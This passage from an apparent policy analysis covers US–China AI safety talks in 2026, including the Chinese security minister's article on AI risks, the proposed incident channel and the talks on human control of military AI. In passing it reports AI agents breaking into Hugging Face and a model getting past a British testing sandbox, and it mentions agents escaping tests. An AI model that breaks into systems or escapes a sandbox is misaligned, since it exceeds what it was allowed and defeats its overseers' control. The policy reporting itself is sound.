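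### A security reason to care

American models have probably done more than any essay to interest Chinese security officials in frontier AI. When Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in spring 2026, Sheehan heard from people who dealt with the Chinese bureaucracy that some officials treated it as one more cyber problem, while others seemed "pretty shook". In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as evidence that AI was advancing fast. It warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises.

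After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. The incident supported Chinese arguments both for controlling agents and for keeping models open.

Chen Yixin's article of 13 September is the clearest sign of the security agencies' interest. Chen, who heads the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's intelligence service and secret police, published it in the CAC's magazine. In the English version in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he begins by describing AI as an arena for rivalry among major powers. He calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement.

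Chen put political security first. According to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, he feared that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes and social media bots to spread rumours and divide society, and that foreign spies would use AI to collect secrets. He also warned that countries with an advantage in AI might invoke national security to restrict technology and monopolise standards. He wrote that countries with better targeting algorithms could gain the initiative on the battlefield (Dima, 2026, *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea*).

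The part of Chen's article closest to frontier safety is about hacking. He called Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, but Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that he didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China. He wanted officials to quickly build a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He did not mention the American calls for a slowdown, and The Business Times found no sign that he had timed the article to answer them.

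Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thinks the article shows that China approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a concern for humanity. His reading seems right for most of the article. In press accounts of it, the danger comes mainly from foreigners and other enemies who use AI against China or the Party, and there is no mention of a Chinese model deceiving its own developers.

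Better cyber defence would still help, because a power company that repairs its software is safer from an American spy, a criminal with a Chinese open-weight model and an AI agent that has escaped from a test. But such defence doesn't require anyone to test Chinese models before release, and it may encourage stronger hacking tools. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, sees Chen's warnings as part of a wider view that Beijing must move faster in using AI to find vulnerabilities.

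The article is useful to the advocates mainly because a security minister wrote it. Now that Chen has called AI a threat to critical infrastructure, other officials can't easily dismiss such warnings as a foreign fashion. But Chen also associated the danger with American models, only weeks after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past a British testing sandbox. In November, Bessent blamed AI-based attacks on Chinese models and called them "dangerous". If each government sees the other's models as the threat, scientists in both countries will find it harder to argue for limits on their own country's models.

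### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks began under President Biden, stopped for two years and resumed under Trump. His administration had at first mocked AI safety, and Gewirtz credits Mythos with changing its mind. These are the main steps:

| Date | What the two sides agreed or discussed | Form |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First official dialogue on AI | Meeting of delegations |
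| Late 2024 | The importance of human control over nuclear weapons | Agreement in principle |
| May 2026 | A new dialogue between the governments | Chinese foreign ministry announcement |
| September 2026 | Dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet by November; a channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet |
| 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions made by AI | Bessent's spoken account |
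| 19 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Trump's spoken remarks |

Progress has been slower than the announcements suggested. In May, Bessent said talks could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no details about the agenda. The talks that led to the incident channel took place in September as part of trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

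The September fact sheet is the most concrete document, but Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would matter more to the advocates than a hotline because it would address dangers before an accident.

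Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions again. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't mention military decisions.

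Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the two governments would have to decide what counts as a major action and how much a person must do to be "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He said China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions. The United States is planning a command for autonomous warfare, so both militaries have reasons to prefer loose definitions.

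Trump's remarks are even vaguer. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". In Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

By early December, the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. The Free Press Journal reported that Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles economic talks with Washington, did not appear to have held a follow-up AI meeting in Shenzhen. The White House had promised a meeting of the new dialogue by November, but none is publicly known.

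### Who would sit at the table

No advocates' institute had a seat of its own in 2024. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation, which also included the science and industry ministries, the NDRC, the CAC and a Party commission on foreign affairs. Sheehan suggests who might take part in a new dialogue. Each of the domestic agencies he considers has some connection to an advocate or a testing body:

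| Chinese agency | Subject it would suit | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| NDRC | AI policy as a whole; a logical leader of the delegation | CnAISDA, which Sheehan was told comes under the NDRC |
| CAC | Testing and standards for frontier models | Zhou Bowen, through TC260's working group |
| Science ministry | Where AI is heading and its long-term effects | Xue Lan, through the ministry's expert committee |
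| Industry ministry | Industrial uses and standards | CAICT |
| Foreign ministry, arms control department | International governance; another possible leader | None known |

The subject of the talks will therefore matter more to the advocates than the title. Chinese officials will need Zhou's colleagues or CAICT to explain how the tests work if the two sides compare ways of testing models, but they may need neither if the talks stay with trade officials. Sheehan also thinks that the Chinese people best able to talk to Americans often have little power at home. The CAC, by contrast, has power but little experience discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

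China's wish to join the international network of safety institutes strengthened the advocates' case at home for CnAISDA. A regular dialogue with the United States could help them in a similar way by creating demand for their knowledge.

Some Chinese scholars had already proposed parts of the September agreement. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called for a way to communicate about AI incidents, along with technical exchanges on testing and joint or parallel exercises. Cai also wanted incident reporting, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined. Their articles came out four months before the White House announced the channel, but that doesn't show they caused it, since Bessent was also pushing for one.

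Sheehan does not expect much from a grand bargain in which each country restrains itself because the other does. He thinks domestic rules will matter more for now, and that talks can at least improve the tests those rules depend on. But even exchanging test methods is delicate, because learning how to test for a dangerous ability may also help a laboratory develop it.

The incident channel would be an easier place to begin, and the advocates and their institutes could do work that it needs. Gong told the Hong Kong forum that the two countries should align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents each must report. Their definitions now differ widely. TC260's 2025 emergency guide covers breaches of "socialist core values", which no American official would want a call about. It does not cover loss of control, which is the main reason to have a hotline.
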